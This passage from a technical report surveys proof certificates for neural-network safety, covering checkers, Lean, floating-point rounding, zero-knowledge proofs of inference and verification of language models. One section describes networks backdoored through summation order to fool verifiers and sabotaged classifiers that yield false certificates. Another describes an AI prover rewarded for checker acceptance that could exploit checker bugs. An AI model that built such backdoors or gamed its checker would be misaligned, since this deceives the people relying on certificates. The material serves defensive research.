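Even this low failure rate matters, because a certificate with one bad leaf does not prove its claim. The 77 failed leaves belonged to 16 of the 113 certificates, so the checker could not fully confirm 14% of the certificates. All 16 claims were still true. Isac and colleagues gave each failed leaf to cvc5, an SMT solver that uses more reliable arithmetic, and it confirmed every one in under 20 seconds. They suggest running a fast verifier first, then using a precise solver to repair the few leaves that fail. If the solver also writes proofs, these can replace the bad ones in the tree.

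Recording the proofs added 5.7% to Marabou's running time on average. Isac and colleagues switched off the parts of Marabou that could not yet produce proofs, so a developer who normally relies on those parts may lose more time. They report that checking was shorter than solving "by a factor of 66.5% on average", which probably means it took about a third as long. This is a much smaller saving than Necula and Lee's. An average certificate has about 13,000 leaves, and the checker has to visit every one.

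The recipient must also trust Marabou's simplification step and the certificate checker. Marabou simplifies each problem before it starts recording the proof, so the certificate covers only the simplified problem. The checker was an ordinary C++ program that used floating-point arithmetic, which rounds nearly every result.

### Proving that the checker is correct

In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024), Desmartin, Isac and colleagues rewrote Marabou's checker in Imandra, which can both run a program and prove theorems about it. The new checker, Imarabou, computes with exact numbers, so rounding errors cannot affect its result.

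They proved the central step, that if the checker accepts the multipliers in a leaf, the leaf's linear constraints have no solution. They also proved that splitting a ReLU into its on and off cases covers every possibility, and that each of Marabou's eight rules for ReLUs is valid. Imandra found the proofs for the eight rules automatically.

Desmartin and colleagues left the final theorem to future work. It would establish that the original claim is true whenever Imarabou accepts a whole tree. The proofs about leaves, splits and rules don't exclude a mistake in the code that combines these parts. For example, the program might apply a valid rule in the wrong branch of the tree. Imandra also remains in the trusted base.

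Imarabou's extra assurance makes checking much slower. For 90 claims about a network that steers a small wheeled robot, Marabou took about 0.92 seconds to find the proofs. The C++ checker took about 0.05 seconds on average to check them, while Imarabou took about 106 seconds, roughly 2,000 times as long. Both checkers accepted every proof. Desmartin and colleagues attribute much of the slowdown to data structures they chose to make it easier to prove the checker correct, and they expect faster ones to help. For now, Imarabou is more useful for auditing a few important certificates than for checking every one.

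Gokavarapu's certificates also avoid rounding. They store every multiplier as an exact fraction, and the checker confirms that the variables cancel exactly. This makes the checker very simple, but the prover must first convert its approximate multipliers to suitable fractions.

Isac and colleagues' format is more tolerant of rounding errors. Suppose rounding changes the first multiplier in the |x| example from 1 to 0.999. The variables no longer cancel exactly, but their ranges limit the leftover terms, and the result is 1.2 ≤ 1.001. This is still false, so the certificate remains valid. A checker can therefore safely accept approximate multipliers as long as its own arithmetic is exact.

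Gokavarapu also shows how a certificate can prove less than the claim it is meant to support. In one example, the claim is that the sum of two ReLU outputs never exceeds ½. A violation can be arbitrarily close to ½, but a basic Farkas certificate needs a definite threshold, so the example derives a contradiction from the assumption that the sum is at least 7/12. This doesn't rule out sums between ½ and 7/12. An *entailment certificate* proves the full claim by using multipliers to combine the known inequalities directly into "the sum is at most ½", without assuming a violation.

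A companion paper, *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025), describes how to assemble a complete tree and reuse parts of it. For example, if the assumptions that ReLU 3 is on and ReLU 7 is off are enough to cause a contradiction, the verifier can record that this combination is impossible and skip every later branch that contains it. This may make both the search and the certificate much shorter. The paper outlines how to measure the benefit on standard benchmarks.

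### Certificates in Lean

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant in which a proof is a data object called a *proof term*. A small program, the *kernel*, checks that the term proves the stated theorem. The format is general enough for any mathematics, so in principle one Lean theorem could cover the world model, the supermartingale argument and the bounds on the neural network.

Writing out millions of leaves as Lean proof terms would be impractically slow. The usual alternative is to write a specialized checker in Lean, prove once that it never accepts a false claim, and then run it on each certificate. If the kernel runs the checker step by step, the recipient still needs to trust only the kernel. Compiling the checker makes it much faster, but then the recipient must also trust the compiler and the computer's arithmetic.

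*TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for defining, running and verifying neural networks in Lean. Each operation in a network has a precise mathematical meaning, and Lean checks certificates from external programs against that meaning.

One supported format is for α,β-CROWN. The certificate lists a range and straight-line bounds for each step of the network, the settings that determine the slopes of those lines, and any ReLUs that the prover has fixed as on or off. The checker recomputes each step and rejects the certificate if the results don't match.

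George and colleagues certified that a small linear classifier of handwritten digits keeps the correct label for 318 of the 360 test images when every pixel changes slightly. Checking took an average of 0.032 milliseconds per image. A linear classifier has no ReLUs and needs no case analysis, so this speed is weak evidence of how quickly larger networks can be checked.

George and colleagues also tried to prove 30 claims about ReLU networks that recognize handwritten digits, in the style of an annual competition for verifiers. TorchLean's own methods proved at most six, and the faster method took about 14 seconds. An external program using a stronger method, α-CROWN, reported proving 13 in about 8 seconds. George and colleagues treat these 13 results as untrusted until Lean has replayed the exported bounds.

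Even the results that George and colleagues call "Lean-verified" rest on more than Lean's kernel. For these runs, TorchLean used the computer's fast floating-point arithmetic. The kernel cannot reason about how that arithmetic behaves, and they list its behavior as an assumption. A Python program that converts the networks and claims for Lean is also outside the proof. "Checked in Lean" can therefore describe anything from a theorem that depends only on the kernel to a program written in Lean that relies on ordinary hardware arithmetic, and the recipient has to ask which it is.

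TorchLean includes a more rigorous but very slow option, a model of 32-bit arithmetic that Lean can reason about bit by bit. When George and colleagues refined a neural controller, one stage took about 0.015 seconds in Python and about 1,212 seconds with the bit-level model, roughly 80,000 times as long. A developer can avoid much of this delay by searching with fast arithmetic and using the rigorous model only to check the result.

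Whether a certificate is available still depends on the verifier and the method. Marabou can write complete proof trees. For the faster α,β-CROWN family, George and colleagues provide a format and a checker, but were still rebuilding its full search in Lean. A verifier can score highly in a verification competition without producing a file that others can check for each claim it proves.

### When the certificate is a function

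Barrier functions, Lyapunov functions and supermartingales are certificates too. The recipient can check the four-state robot's supermartingale by hand.

With continuous states such as position and speed, the function alone is not enough. Its inequality has to hold at infinitely many points, so a recipient who gets only the function would have to run a verifier again to confirm that it does. This takes a lot of computation and puts the whole verifier back into the trusted base.

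A better certificate also contains the proof of the inequality. It divides the states into cells and supplies bounds or multipliers for each one. The checker confirms that the cells cover the whole region and that the inequality holds in each. For Kong and colleagues' five-variable system, this would require hundreds of thousands of small proofs.

Some conditions involve the slope of the function, such as the requirement that a Lyapunov function decrease in continuous time. To check these, the checker needs correct derivatives of a neural network. George and colleagues proved in Lean that their method for computing derivatives is correct for exact arithmetic, provided that the rule for each basic operation is correct. This removes one more piece of software from the trusted base.

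### Checkable but not readable

A proof that a machine can check may be far too long for a person to read. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a SAT solver to find out whether one can colour each whole number from 1 to n red or blue so that no triple satisfying a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, is all one colour. They found that this is possible for n up to 7,824 but not for 7,825.

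The certificate for 7,824 is a colouring that fits on a few printed pages, but the one for 7,825 has to rule out every colouring and took up about 200 terabytes. A compressed version of 68 gigabytes is enough to regenerate the rest. Computers have checked this proof, but it does not give people a short explanation of why colouring fails at exactly 7,825.

An unreadable proof is enough for a recipient who only wants to know whether a claim is true, but a readable one also shows which facts matter. The robot's supermartingale shows how much extra risk the certificate can tolerate in each state, so an engineer can see where a small error in the world model would invalidate it. This information is much harder to extract from a tree with thousands of leaves.

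### How a checker can accept a false proof

Rounding can make a checker find a contradiction where none exists. The inequalities a ≥ 0.1, b ≥ 0.2 and a + b ≤ 0.3 have a solution, a = 0.1 and b = 0.2. But a checker that uses standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic computes 0.1 + 0.2 as 0.30000000000000004, which is larger than 0.3. If these inequalities described a violation in a leaf, the checker would wrongly treat them as unsatisfiable and accept the leaf.

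Somebody can look for inputs where even an error this small matters. George and colleagues cite 2020 work by Jia and Rinard that exploited numerical errors to refute claims of robustness. A checker that uses exact fractions from the start avoids the problem. A faster remedy is to round every bound in the direction that makes a contradiction harder to reach. The checker may then reject some valid proofs, but it will not accept a false one because of rounding.

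Proof assistants don't have this problem when they work with exact numbers, but they let users add *axioms*, statements that the kernel accepts without proof. If a supplier adds a false axiom, the kernel may accept a false theorem even though it has worked as designed. Lean also has a placeholder called "sorry" that can stand in for any missing proof while work is unfinished. Lean warns about it, but a recipient who sees only the finished theorem may never see the warning.

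Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, including the placeholder that stands in for a missing proof. The recipient should produce that list on their own computer and compare it with the few standard axioms of ordinary mathematics. Assumptions about the world, such as the top speed of people in a warehouse, belong in the statement of the theorem, where readers will notice them. Even with no extra axioms, the theorem may not be the one the buyer needs.

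The kernel can also have bugs. The developers of Rocq, a proof assistant formerly known as Coq, publish a list of critical bugs found in it, some of which allowed users to prove a contradiction. A contradiction can be used to prove anything, including that an unsafe robot is safe. People who write proofs by hand are unlikely to trigger such a bug by accident, because doing so usually takes a strange combination of features.

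An AI prover may be more likely than a human user to find a bug in the checker. Developers can train a prover by rewarding it whenever the checker accepts its output, so it gets the same reward for exploiting a bug as for producing a real proof. A prover that tries millions of unusual proofs can find such an exploit without anyone intending it. This complicates Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal, because the checker has to withstand a much more thorough search for its faults than human users would make.

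Running a second checker is the most practical defence against a proof that exploits a kernel bug. Lean can export its proofs to a file, and several people have written separate programs that check such files. The exploit will usually fail in another kernel unless both have the same bug. The recipient should also run the checkers in a fresh process that contains none of the supplier's code, because a Lean file can run programs while Lean processes it, and a malicious file could use them to interfere with the check or change what appears on the screen.

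## Making sure the certificate covers the system that runs

A checker that computes with exact fractions makes no rounding errors, but the proof it checks may describe a different network from the deployed one. Most proofs describe a network that computes with real numbers, while the network in the robot rounds nearly every result. The warehouse owner also needs evidence that the robot runs the weights and software named in the certificate.

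### The order of a sum

A 32-bit floating-point number holds 24 significant binary digits. Between 2²⁴ (16,777,216) and 2²⁵ it can therefore represent only even whole numbers, and a computer rounds 2²⁴ + 1 back to 2²⁴. In this arithmetic,

(2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ = 0, but (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 = 1.

If a neuron feeds this sum into a ReLU, the neuron is off when the terms are added in one order and on when they are added in the other. Exact arithmetic gives 1 in either order, so a proof about real numbers covers only the case where the neuron is on.

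The order often depends on details that nobody writes down. A GPU divides a long sum among many processors, and the division can change with the chip, the software library and the number of inputs in a batch. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) points out that ONNX, a common file format for exchanging networks, doesn't record enough detail to verify the arithmetic.

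### Networks built to fool verifiers

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, tested whether verifiers detect such differences. They added a detector neuron to a network that recognizes handwritten digits. The neuron computes a sum like the one above, and its result depends only on the computing environment, not on the image. One result leaves the network's output unchanged, and the other shifts the scores of all ten digits by one place, so that the network gives the wrong answer.

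Two of the five backdoored networks react to the precision of the arithmetic, and the other three react to the order of summation. A network classifies 98.11% of test images correctly when its backdoor is inactive and 0.11% when it is active. One network worked normally when a GPU processed ten images at a time with the PyTorch library, but failed on almost every image when the same GPU processed them one at a time.

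Szász and colleagues then ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on 100 images. A network is robust on an image if no change below a chosen size alters its answer. The complete verifiers had found the original network robust on 97 of the images, but a correct verifier should find a backdoored network robust on none.

| What triggers the backdoor | Configurations that missed it |
|---|---|
| Precision | 10 of 10 |
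| Order of summation, easy version | 0 of 10 |
| Order of summation, harder version | 6 of 10 |
| Order of summation, hardest version | 10 of 10 |

One of the verifiers, MIPVerify, declared 97 images safe for a network that misclassifies nearly every image when run in 32-bit arithmetic. DeepPoly and DeepZ, whose developers say they are sound for floating-point arithmetic, wrongly declared 96 and 94 images safe, respectively.

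Some of these verifiers handle rounding carefully by calculating a range for each sum, rounding its lower end down and its upper end up. But if such a verifier adds (1 + 1) + 2²⁴, every step is exact and the range contains only 2²⁴ + 2. A computer that starts from the large number gets (2²⁴ + 1) + 1 = 2²⁴, which is outside the range. Szász and colleagues prove that this method is sound for a sum if the verifier adds in the same order as the deployed network. If the deployed order can vary, the verifier can miss possible results, depending on the order it uses.

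The hardest backdoor never activated in any of the eight environments Szász and colleagues tried, so those wrong verdicts concern a failure that is possible but was not observed. The detectors also contain enormous weights, which an inspector could easily spot, although the researchers suggest ways to hide them. Their experiment shows what a malicious supplier could do, but not how often rounding invalidates certificates for honestly trained networks.

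Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined both cases using a formally verified certifier that computes in exact arithmetic. For three ordinary image classifiers, false certificates appeared only for image changes of about two millionths or less. A search at the distances people certify in practice found none.

Murray then sabotaged the digit classifier by adding one million to every neuron in its last hidden layer and subtracting the effect in the next layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel. But neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers near one million are 1/16 apart, so the addition destroys detail that the subtraction can't restore. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 images. Murray found counterexamples for 24 of these. The same sabotage of a network that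 recognizes objects in photographs produced 370 false certificates, or 7.9% of those issued.

For small 32-bit networks, rounding is a minor risk if the buyer trusts whoever chose the weights. Without that trust, the buyer needs a proof that accounts for rounding.

### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to leave room for rounding in the proof. The cart's invariant requires r ≥ (e + 0.1)/0.2, where e is the network's largest error. If rounding can change the output by at most δ, the condition becomes

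r ≥ (e + δ + 0.1)/0.2.

With e = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, r can be 0.8, and the cart still never reaches the edge. The proof works for any δ below 0.05. Someone has to prove the bound on δ, because δ could be very large in a sabotaged network.

Murray calculates such a bound layer by layer. Each layer can multiply the error in its input by a limited factor, and adds rounding errors of its own. The certifier approves an image only if the winning class's lead over every other class exceeds the largest reduction the permitted change could cause, plus the possible rounding errors on the original and altered images. It rejected every counterexample that Murray had found and certified no images for the sabotaged networks.

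The loss from this extra caution was small on five of six networks. For the digit classifier, the share of images both correctly classified and certified fell from 95.40% to 95.17%. For the network trained on photographs, it fell from 35.95% to 16.96%, but comparing the network with a 64-bit copy of itself before deployment raised it to 27.52%. Certification took between 2 and 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop. *Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap* (2026), a paper on embedded systems, calls the existing remedies far too inefficient for practical use. Murray's timings suggest this is too pessimistic for small, fully connected networks.

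Murray's method certified nothing for 16-bit arithmetic. This is a serious limitation because large models commonly run at 16 bits or fewer. The proof assistant Rocq has checked the theory, but the certifier is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python.

Developers can also avoid floating-point arithmetic by *quantizing* the network (storing its numbers with few digits) and running it on whole numbers. Whole-number sums give the same result in any order, provided they never exceed the largest number the hardware can store. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) shows that for linear specifications, verifying a quantized network is in NP, as it is for a network that uses real numbers. Specifications about individual bits can make verification harder. Quantizing may also make the network less accurate.

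Another option is to fix the order of every operation, so that the prover can follow it exactly. Libraries with reproducible operations exist, but *TAO* (2025) reports that they substantially reduce performance and take a lot of engineering work. TAO instead accepts any result within a tolerance and resolves disputes by tracing them to a single operation. A safety proof that relies on TAO would have to allow for the tolerance, as the cart's proof allows for δ.

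The most direct approach is to translate the network into C code and verify the code. This covers the real order of operations, but Murray notes that the networks in the benchmark by Manino and colleagues have at most 170,000 parameters, and that program verifiers solve few of the benchmark's problems.

### How the 2026 competition handled rounding

Rounding also causes trouble when a verifier reports a violation. Suppose the claim is that |x| never exceeds 1 for x from −1 to 1. The claim is true, but if the judges allow an error of 0.0001, a tool can submit x = 1.00005 as a counterexample. Another tool could prove the same claim, and both results would be valid under the rules.

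*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes how the organizers closed this loophole. The input now has to satisfy the specification exactly. The organizers run the network on that input in a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program for executing networks, and check the output. If the output misses the forbidden region by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but its counterexample can't be used to penalize another tool that answered "safe".

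Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because ONNX Runtime rounds too. A correct answer earns 10 points, but a tool could prove a claim correctly for real numbers and still lose 150 if a rival found an input that violates the claim only after rounding.

### Naming the exact files

A *cryptographic hash* turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Changing one bit of the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to produce two files that share one. A certificate can use hashes to identify what it covers. For the warehouse robot, that should include:

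- the weights, in the number format that the robot uses
- the compiled program that runs them, with any emergency stop that belongs to the claim
- the safety specification and the world model
- a record of the chip, the libraries and settings such as the batch size

A hash of the weights alone would not be enough, because the backdoored network had the same weights, and so the same hash, when it worked for ten images and when it failed for one.

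If the owner has the files, they can simply recompute the hashes and run the checker on those same files. If the supplier provided a separate copy for the checker, the result might not apply to the files the owner runs.

A supplier who wants to keep the weights secret can publish a *Merkle root* instead. The supplier divides the file into blocks, hashes each block, hashes the results in pairs and continues until one hash, the root, remains. If the file has 1,024 blocks, the supplier can later reveal one and prove it belongs to the file by supplying ten other hashes. A published value that fixes data in this way is called a *commitment*.

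A commitment does not show that the supplier uses the committed model. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a company selling access to a language model could save money unnoticed, such as switching to a smaller model, storing the weights less precisely or returning a cached answer. Song's commitment covers the weights, number formats, hidden prompts and rule for choosing words, but customers still need evidence that the supplier used them for each response.

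### Attestation by the hardware

With *hardware attestation*, a chip signs a statement about the software it has loaded, using a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The customer checks the signature and compares the software's hash with the one in the certificate. This adds little overhead, and it covers the real program, including its floating-point behavior.

Song notes that attestation shifts the customer's trust to the chip manufacturer's keys and firmware, and to the chip's resistance to attacks that infer secrets from its timing or power use. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the guarantee for Nvidia's H100 excludes sophisticated physical attacks. The supplier often has physical access to the chip, so a customer who fears a determined and well-funded supplier may want stronger evidence.

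### Proofs about a secret model

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces a recipient that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The statement might be "This response came from the model with this commitment".

The recipient can check the computation without repeating it. Suppose a layer multiplies a weight matrix W by inputs X, and the supplier claims the result is Y. The recipient can pick a random vector r and compare Y·r with W·(X·r), which takes far fewer operations than multiplying the matrices. If Y is wrong, the two will almost certainly differ. Modern systems reduce the check further, to a single random combination of all the weights. The supplier proves that this combination matches the commitment, so the recipient never needs W.

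This is weaker than a logical proof in one respect. Unlike a false theorem, which has no valid proof, a false statement about a committed model may have a proof that the recipient would accept. Security depends on nobody being able to find such a proof in practice.

The arithmetic in these proofs works with whole numbers, so most systems prove a quantized (whole-number) version of the model. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) defines such a version of Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model. Its most likely next token (a word or part of a word) matches that of the original 16-bit model in 86.3% of positions. The proof doesn't cover the original, so the company has to serve the quantized version. Serving it would also remove the rounding problem from a safety certificate, because every machine would compute exactly the same function.

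Proving times have fallen enough to make large models feasible. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured the older system zkLLM, and Solberg reports results for Sable and for FlashProve, a system from Anthropic:

| System | Parameters in the model | What was proved | Proving time | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion | One run | 388 s | Yes |
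| Sable | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | No |
| FlashProve | 401 billion | 24 windows of 1,024 tokens | About 220 s | Yes |

The hardware and guarantees differ. FlashProve's model uses 16 billion of its parameters for each token, and by default each proof confirms only one generated token. Sable's proof covers the whole reply, including the random choices, but repeated proofs would leak secret weights after about 20,000 uses. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a reply as to compute it. Solberg estimates the cost at 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens.

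Song objects that companies don't serve these whole-number versions, and proposes checking the real floating-point computation instead. FlashProve-Next selects random pieces of the computation and proves that each is correct within a rounding tolerance. If at least half of the computation is wrong, the probability that 105 samples all miss the error is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵. But with the default settings, a company could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, every time without failing the check. That may be acceptable for detecting a cheaper model, but it is far too loose for a safety certificate, since changing one token can turn a safe command into a dangerous one. The largest complete proof of this kind that Song times took 450 seconds, for a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

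All these systems prove that a model ran correctly, not that it is safe. A supplier could use them to show that a secret model passed a fixed test, by proving its response to each prompt. At Sable's speed, proving the responses to 520 prompts of 4,096 tokens each would take about 13 hours on one GPU. The limits that Kaur describes for tests would still apply.

A supplier could also prove in zero knowledge that a checker accepted a safety certificate for the committed weights. This is possible in principle because the checker is an ordinary program, and the buyer would learn that the secret model meets a public specification for every permitted input. The proof could take a great deal of computation if the check has thousands of leaves, but much less for the robot's supermartingale, which takes only a few multiplications to check.

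### When the system changes

Any change to a file changes its hash, so the certificate no longer applies. The claim may still be true, but its status is "unknown" until somebody checks it again. How much work this takes depends on what changed:

| Change | What may carry over | What needs a new proof |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, pruning or quantizing the network | World model, specification and invariant | Bounds on the network's outputs |
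| New compiler, library, chip or batch size | Proof about the real-number network | Bound on rounding |
| New tool, sensor or motor | Bounds on the network's outputs, if its permitted inputs stay the same | World model and proof over time |

Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on new data, can alter every weight, but the old multipliers may still work. The certificate for the network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) showed that its output stays below 1.2 for x from −1 to 1. If fine-tuning multiplies the first ReLU by 1.01, the old multipliers leave an extra term of 0.01·ReLU(x), which is at most 0.01. The certificate then ends in 1.2 ≤ 1.01, which is still a contradiction, so the checker can accept it for the new weights without any search. In a larger certificate, the prover can keep the old tree of cases and repair only the leaves that fail.

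Bounding the difference between the old and new networks is sometimes easier. If the new controller's output is always within 0.02 of the old one's, the cart's e rises from 0.05 to at most 0.07, and the invariant holds with r = 0.85. Network changes and rounding errors share the same margin, so their total must stay below 0.05. As Murray notes, methods that compare a network with its pruned or quantized version assume that both compute with real numbers, so rounding needs its own bound.

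The supplier may also want to prove how the new weights were produced. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) develops zero-knowledge proofs of training for language models. For a 512-token challenge, the covered part of the computation took 15.7 seconds to prove for the smallest model (0.125 billion parameters) and 130.6 seconds for the largest (13 billion). Such a proof can show where the weights came from, but the new model still needs its own safety proof.

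A new tool gives the system actions that the old proof didn't cover. Suppose the warehouse robot gets a horn. If it sounds the horn near a person, it makes contact with probability 0.005, returns to the aisle with probability 0.96 and otherwise finishes. The expected next value of the old supermartingale is then 0.96 × 0.0012 + 0.005 = 0.00615, which is below its value of 0.012 near a person. Checking this one extra inequality extends the bound to the robot with a horn, provided the horn doesn't change the other probabilities. If people get used to the horn and stop stepping aside, the old inequalities also need to be rechecked.

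## Proofs about language models and other large networks

A supplier can prove that a language model with hundreds of billions of parameters ran correctly, but proofs about what such a model will say are far more limited. The largest model with published, provable safety bounds appears to be Llama-3.3-70B, with 70 billion parameters. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) bounded the probability that the model's answer to one given prompt breaks a fixed rule, such as "reveal none of these 3,294 email addresses". The answers were at most 32 tokens (about 25 words).

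Proofs about a whole model's output that cover many inputs at once exist only for much smaller models, such as GPT-2 from 2019, and they concern tiny changes to a prompt or one narrow skill. Nobody appears to have proved that a general-purpose language model never helps with a dangerous task, whatever the prompt.

### More prompts than anyone could test

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different prompts of 1,000 tokens. A computer that had tested a billion billion prompts per second since the Big Bang would have finished fewer than 10³⁶ of them.

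Even a claim limited to rewordings of one prompt covers too many inputs to check one by one. If each of 100 words can take five forms, there are 5¹⁰⁰ versions, or about 8 × 10⁶⁹. The verifier therefore has to handle whole sets of inputs at once, as it does for ReLU networks.

Transformers make this harder because attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much precision a verifier can lose by bounding such quantities separately. Attention gives each token a weight, and the weights always add up to 1. Suppose a verifier finds that three weights lie between 0.5 and 0.7, between 0.3 and 0.5, and between 0.2 and 0.4. Taken separately, these ranges allow the first two weights to be equal, so the verifier can't prove that the first token gets the most attention. But the three lower limits add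 up to 1, so the weights must be exactly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

### Small changes to the embeddings

A transformer first converts each token into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. Zhang and colleagues let all these numbers vary slightly and tried to prove that GPT-2's most likely next token stayed the same. They succeeded for 45 of 50 prompts when they compared that token with the 20 most likely candidates, but for only 20 of 50 when they included the whole vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

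The permitted changes are at most about 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so the certified region contains no other text. For an attacker who can only type, the certificate covers a single prompt, which running the model once would be enough to check.

These results are also not proofs. After the first layer, the method replaces the network with a linear approximation and needs a bound on the error. A provable bound exists, but in a test on a small transformer it was at least 75 times as large as an estimate from random samples. For GPT-2, Zhang and colleagues use a sampled estimate, doubled for safety. They call their certificates sound, and an adversarial search found no false certificates in 450 trials, but sampling can miss the worst-case error.

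The computation required rises steeply with model size. For a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, the proofs covered only which token receives the most attention in an early layer. Certification took about 45 minutes per sample and succeeded in 41% of cases, although a search for counterexamples suggests that the property may hold in up to 91%.

### Replacing words

Replacing words with synonyms is a more realistic change, but the embeddings of synonyms are much further apart. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) encloses the embeddings of each word's synonyms in the smallest convex shape that contains them all. A hundred such shapes cover all 8 × 10⁶⁹ versions of the 100-word prompt, along with many points in between that correspond to no text.

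Verifiers can't yet carry such a set through a whole language model, so Ladner and Althoff examine one layer at a time. They compare each layer with an *interpretable replacement network*, whose active units, or *features*, people can label with concepts. An auditor might use those labels to flag a dangerous request, so it matters whether the replacement computes the same thing as the layer.

For GPT-2, the provable gap between the original and its stand-in grows in later layers. Retraining one stand-in with verification in mind cut this gap by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of its 20 most active features provably stayed in the top 20 under the permitted changes. An auditor who relied on the other features would have no guarantee that they stay active when the text is reworded.

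The input set for each layer also comes from sampled rewordings, so it may omit states that other rewordings produce. Joining the layers into one proof would require each layer's outputs to fit inside the next layer's input set. Ladner and Althoff report that their sets are still about five times too small at the sixth layer.

In many cases, even a better verifier couldn't prove that synonyms never change the prediction, because they do change it. Replacing a single word with a dictionary synonym changed GPT-2's predicted next token in 21% of cases. Stability is also a poor substitute for safety, because many such changes are harmless, and a model that gave the same dangerous instructions for every rewording of a request would pass a stability test.

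### Randomised smoothing

*Randomised smoothing* avoids the problem of size by treating the model as a black box. For example, a filter that decides whether a prompt is harmful can make many copies of the prompt, blank out each word with probability 90%, judge every copy and take a majority vote.

If an attacker replaces three words, a copy is affected only if at least one of the replacements is not blanked out, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. If the filter classified 80% of the original copies as harmful, it will classify at least 53% of the altered copies as harmful. That is still a majority, so the verdict doesn't change. With four replaced words, the guaranteed share falls to 46%, so the verdict is no longer guaranteed.

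Wadhwa and colleagues note that guarantees of this kind are statistical. The 80% is estimated from a finite number of copies, so the conclusion holds only with some level of confidence. The conclusion applies to the voting filter, which has to work with prompts missing nine words in ten, and does not cover an attacker who rewrites the whole request.

### The probability of a bad answer to one prompt

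Language models sample each token from a probability distribution, so one prompt can lead to many answers. The possible answers form a tree in which each branch adds a token, and the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities along its path. Wadhwa and colleagues' verifier, BEAVER, repeatedly takes the most probable unfinished answer and runs the model to get the probability of every possible next token. It passes finished answers to a program that checks whether they follow the rule.

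Suppose a search has found finished answers with a total probability of 90% that obey the rule and 3% that break it, leaving 7% unresolved. The probability of a violation is then between 3% and 10%. The bounds are valid whenever the search stops, and a longer search narrows them.

The researchers tried 300 prompts per task, most of them designed to provoke bad answers. They called a prompt risky if the probability of a violation was provably above 10%, and safe if it was provably at most 10%. For Llama-3.3-70B the results were:

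| Task | Risky | Safe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid toxic text | 279 | 1 | 20 |
| Avoid insecure code | 155 | 25 | 120 |

Verification took about two minutes per prompt. "Safe" is a weak label here because it allows one bad answer in ten and relies on a neural network to classify answers as toxic. Longer answers are harder to verify because the number of plausible answers grows quickly with length.

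For models that reason before they answer, BEAVER bounds only the final answer that follows a sampled chain of reasoning. Among chains containing draft code that passed the security rules, the final answer was still provably risky after 22% for one such model and 49% for another.

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, search for harmful answers rather than likely ones. They use patterns in the model's activations to steer it towards harmful text, then add up the probabilities that the original model assigns to the harmful answers they find. The total is a valid lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer, even if the steering works badly. This bound can prove that a prompt is dangerous but not that it is safe.

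### Shorter proofs from understanding a network

All these methods need little or no understanding of how the network does its task. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such understanding can shorten a proof. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a network's weights which algorithm it has learned.

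"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" describes 102 strategies for proving a lower bound on the accuracy of tiny transformers. The researchers trained 151 of these models, each with one attention head, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are only about 16.8 million possible inputs, so they could also run the models on all of them and compare the bounds with the true accuracy, which averaged 99.92%.

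The transformers had learned a simple algorithm. They attend more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Increasing a number by one multiplies its attention by about 3.4, so if the input contains 40 and 37, the 37 gets about a fortieth as much attention as the 40.

One proof uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average. Suppose the largest number is 40 and the last number is 5. If the model is right whenever the other positions contain only 5, 37 and 40, and whenever they contain only 5, 12 and 40, then it is also right when 12 and 37 appear together. The proof therefore only has to check sequences with at most three distinct numbers. It counts the model as wrong wherever this check fails, which lowers the accuracy bound.

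Shorter proofs group small numbers together and assume the worst about each group:

| Proof strategy | Proved accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion | 1 billion |
| At most three distinct numbers | 95.3% | 34 million | 16,000 |
| Group small numbers | 70.2% | 2 million | 8,000 |
| The same, without an averaging trick | 34.9% | 2 million | 8,000 |

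The figures are averages over the 151 models, and the last two columns are rounded. The number of operations measures the length of the proof. *Unexplained dimensions* are the values one still needs to describe the model's behaviour after accepting the structure the proof assumes.

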